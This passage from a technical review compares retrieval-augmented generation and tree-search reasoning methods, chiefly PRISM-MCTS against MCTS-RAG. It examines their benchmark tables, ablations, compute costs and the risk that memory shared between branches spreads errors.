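Self-Correcting RAG's lead over other RAG systems was modest. RECOMP, which summarizes documents before the model reads them, averaged 34.8% exact match, and CRAG, which searches the web when its first results look unreliable, averaged 34.3%. CRAG did better than Self-Correcting RAG on two of the six datasets. Plain RAG with the new passage selection scored 34.5%, about the same as both, without any tree search.

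In a further test, F1 rose from 36.1 with one simulation to 40.5 with eight and 45.8 with 24, then leveled off at 46.1 with 64. But the figures for one simulation are identical to those for plain RAG, which suggests that this run also left out passage selection. With selection and no search, F1 was 42.3. Compared with that score, 24 simulations would add 3.5 points rather than almost 10, and eight would do worse than no search.

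These tests did not include a version that used the same amount of computation without a tree, for example by sampling a few dozen answers from the selected passages and keeping the one with the highest NLI reward. The gain in faithfulness could therefore come from the scorer alone.

### Notes shared between branches

In an ordinary search tree, a branch influences its siblings only through visit counts and average scores. Each branch's prompt contains only its own steps, so the model can make the same mistake in five branches. *PRISM-MCTS* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a system from Tencent, also lets branches share text.

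A process reward model scores every new step. Steps that reach an upper threshold go into a memory of "heuristics", and steps at or below a lower threshold go into a memory of "fallacies". A language model acting as memory manager condenses the entries and removes repetition. Whenever the search expands a node anywhere in the tree, the model generating the next steps receives both memories and can reuse steps that scored well or avoid ones that scored poorly.

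The paper illustrates this with the parabola y = x² − 2x + m, which crosses the x-axis at A and B and has its vertex at V. The task is to find m so that triangle VAB is equilateral. One branch calculates the discriminant as 4 − 4m, and this step scores 0.9 and becomes a heuristic. Another concludes that m = 1, which is wrong because the curve would then touch the axis at only one point. That step scores 0.1 and becomes a fallacy. A later branch can start from the discriminant, avoid the wrong value and find m = −2.

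The memory affects expansion but not the selection rule. UCT uses a fixed constant, and the paper gives neither its value nor those of the two thresholds. The paper's UCT formula and published algorithm differ by a factor of √2 in the bonus, so someone who copied the constant could get a bonus 41% larger or 29% smaller than intended.

Cheng and colleagues ran MCTS-RAG and PRISM-MCTS with the same two models. The table gives accuracy in percent.

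| Benchmark | Model | Single chain | MCTS-RAG | PRISM-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4.1-mini | 47.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Qwen3-30B | 45.8 | 63.6 | 65.2 |
| FoolMeTwice | GPT-4.1-mini | 68.3 | 69.5 | 70.5 |
| FoolMeTwice | Qwen3-30B | 62.7 | 70.5 | 68.0 |
| MATH-500, hardest level | GPT-4.1-mini | 79.3 | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| MATH-500, hardest level | Qwen3-30B | 75.1 | 94.0 | 93.3 |
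| AIME 2025 | GPT-4.1-mini | 48.7 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-30B | 53.3 | 66.7 | 63.3 |

PRISM-MCTS scored higher in five of the eight comparisons and lower in three. Judging by the percentages, no difference exceeds about five questions, so the two methods were about equally accurate. The results also provide a partial check on MCTS-RAG's earlier GPQA score. MCTS-RAG reached about 64% here with two newer models, while Hu and colleagues reported 74.3% with the older, smaller Llama-3.1-8B, though the two groups may have used different documents.

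The clearer advantage of PRISM-MCTS is a smaller search. With GPT-4.1-mini on GPQA, it explored an average of 8.4 reasoning paths per question, compared with 18.8 for MCTS-RAG. With Qwen3-30B on AIME 2025, the averages were 2.4 and 6.7. These counts leave out calls to the reward model and memory manager, and the longer prompts that carry the memories. The paper doesn't report total tokens or model calls, so computation could have fallen by much less than the number of paths.

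Cheng and colleagues attribute the smaller search to the memory, but their ablation on mathematics suggests another cause. When they removed both memories, the search still explored only about three paths per problem, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 82% to 77%. The memory therefore seems to improve accuracy at a given number of paths, and something else, perhaps the reward model or the stopping rule, keeps that number low. Without the memory, the tree search was also slightly less accurate than a single chain from GPT-4.1-mini, which scored 79.3%.

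PRISM-MCTS includes no such ablation on GPQA or FoolMeTwice, the two benchmarks closest to factual accuracy. It beat the single chain by 17 to 19 points on GPQA, but the paper doesn't show how much of that gain came from memory, the reward model or search. Retrieval may also have contributed. The paper mentions it when discussing the results, but the published algorithm has no retrieval step.

The FoolMeTwice scores in the main comparison were obtained with Gemini-2.5-Pro, a stronger model, as both scorer and memory manager, which raises the same concern as GPT-4's role in HaluSearch. Here a test addresses that concern by giving both roles to a trained model with 4 billion parameters. Exact-match accuracy on FoolMeTwice did not change with either base model, but the search needed more paths, 14.9 instead of 10.6 with GPT-4.1-mini.

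Branches that share text can also share mistakes. Without a shared memory, a wrong first step in the film question raises the value of its own branch but doesn't change the text of the other branch. With one, "*Schindler's List* won Best Picture in 1994" could enter the heuristics because of its high score, and the model would then read it when extending the *Forrest Gump* branch. A correct step with an undeserved low score could become a warning to every later branch. UCT can still return to a neglected branch, but the new steps there would no longer be independent of the first error. Cheng and colleagues do not report how many entries in either memory were wrong.
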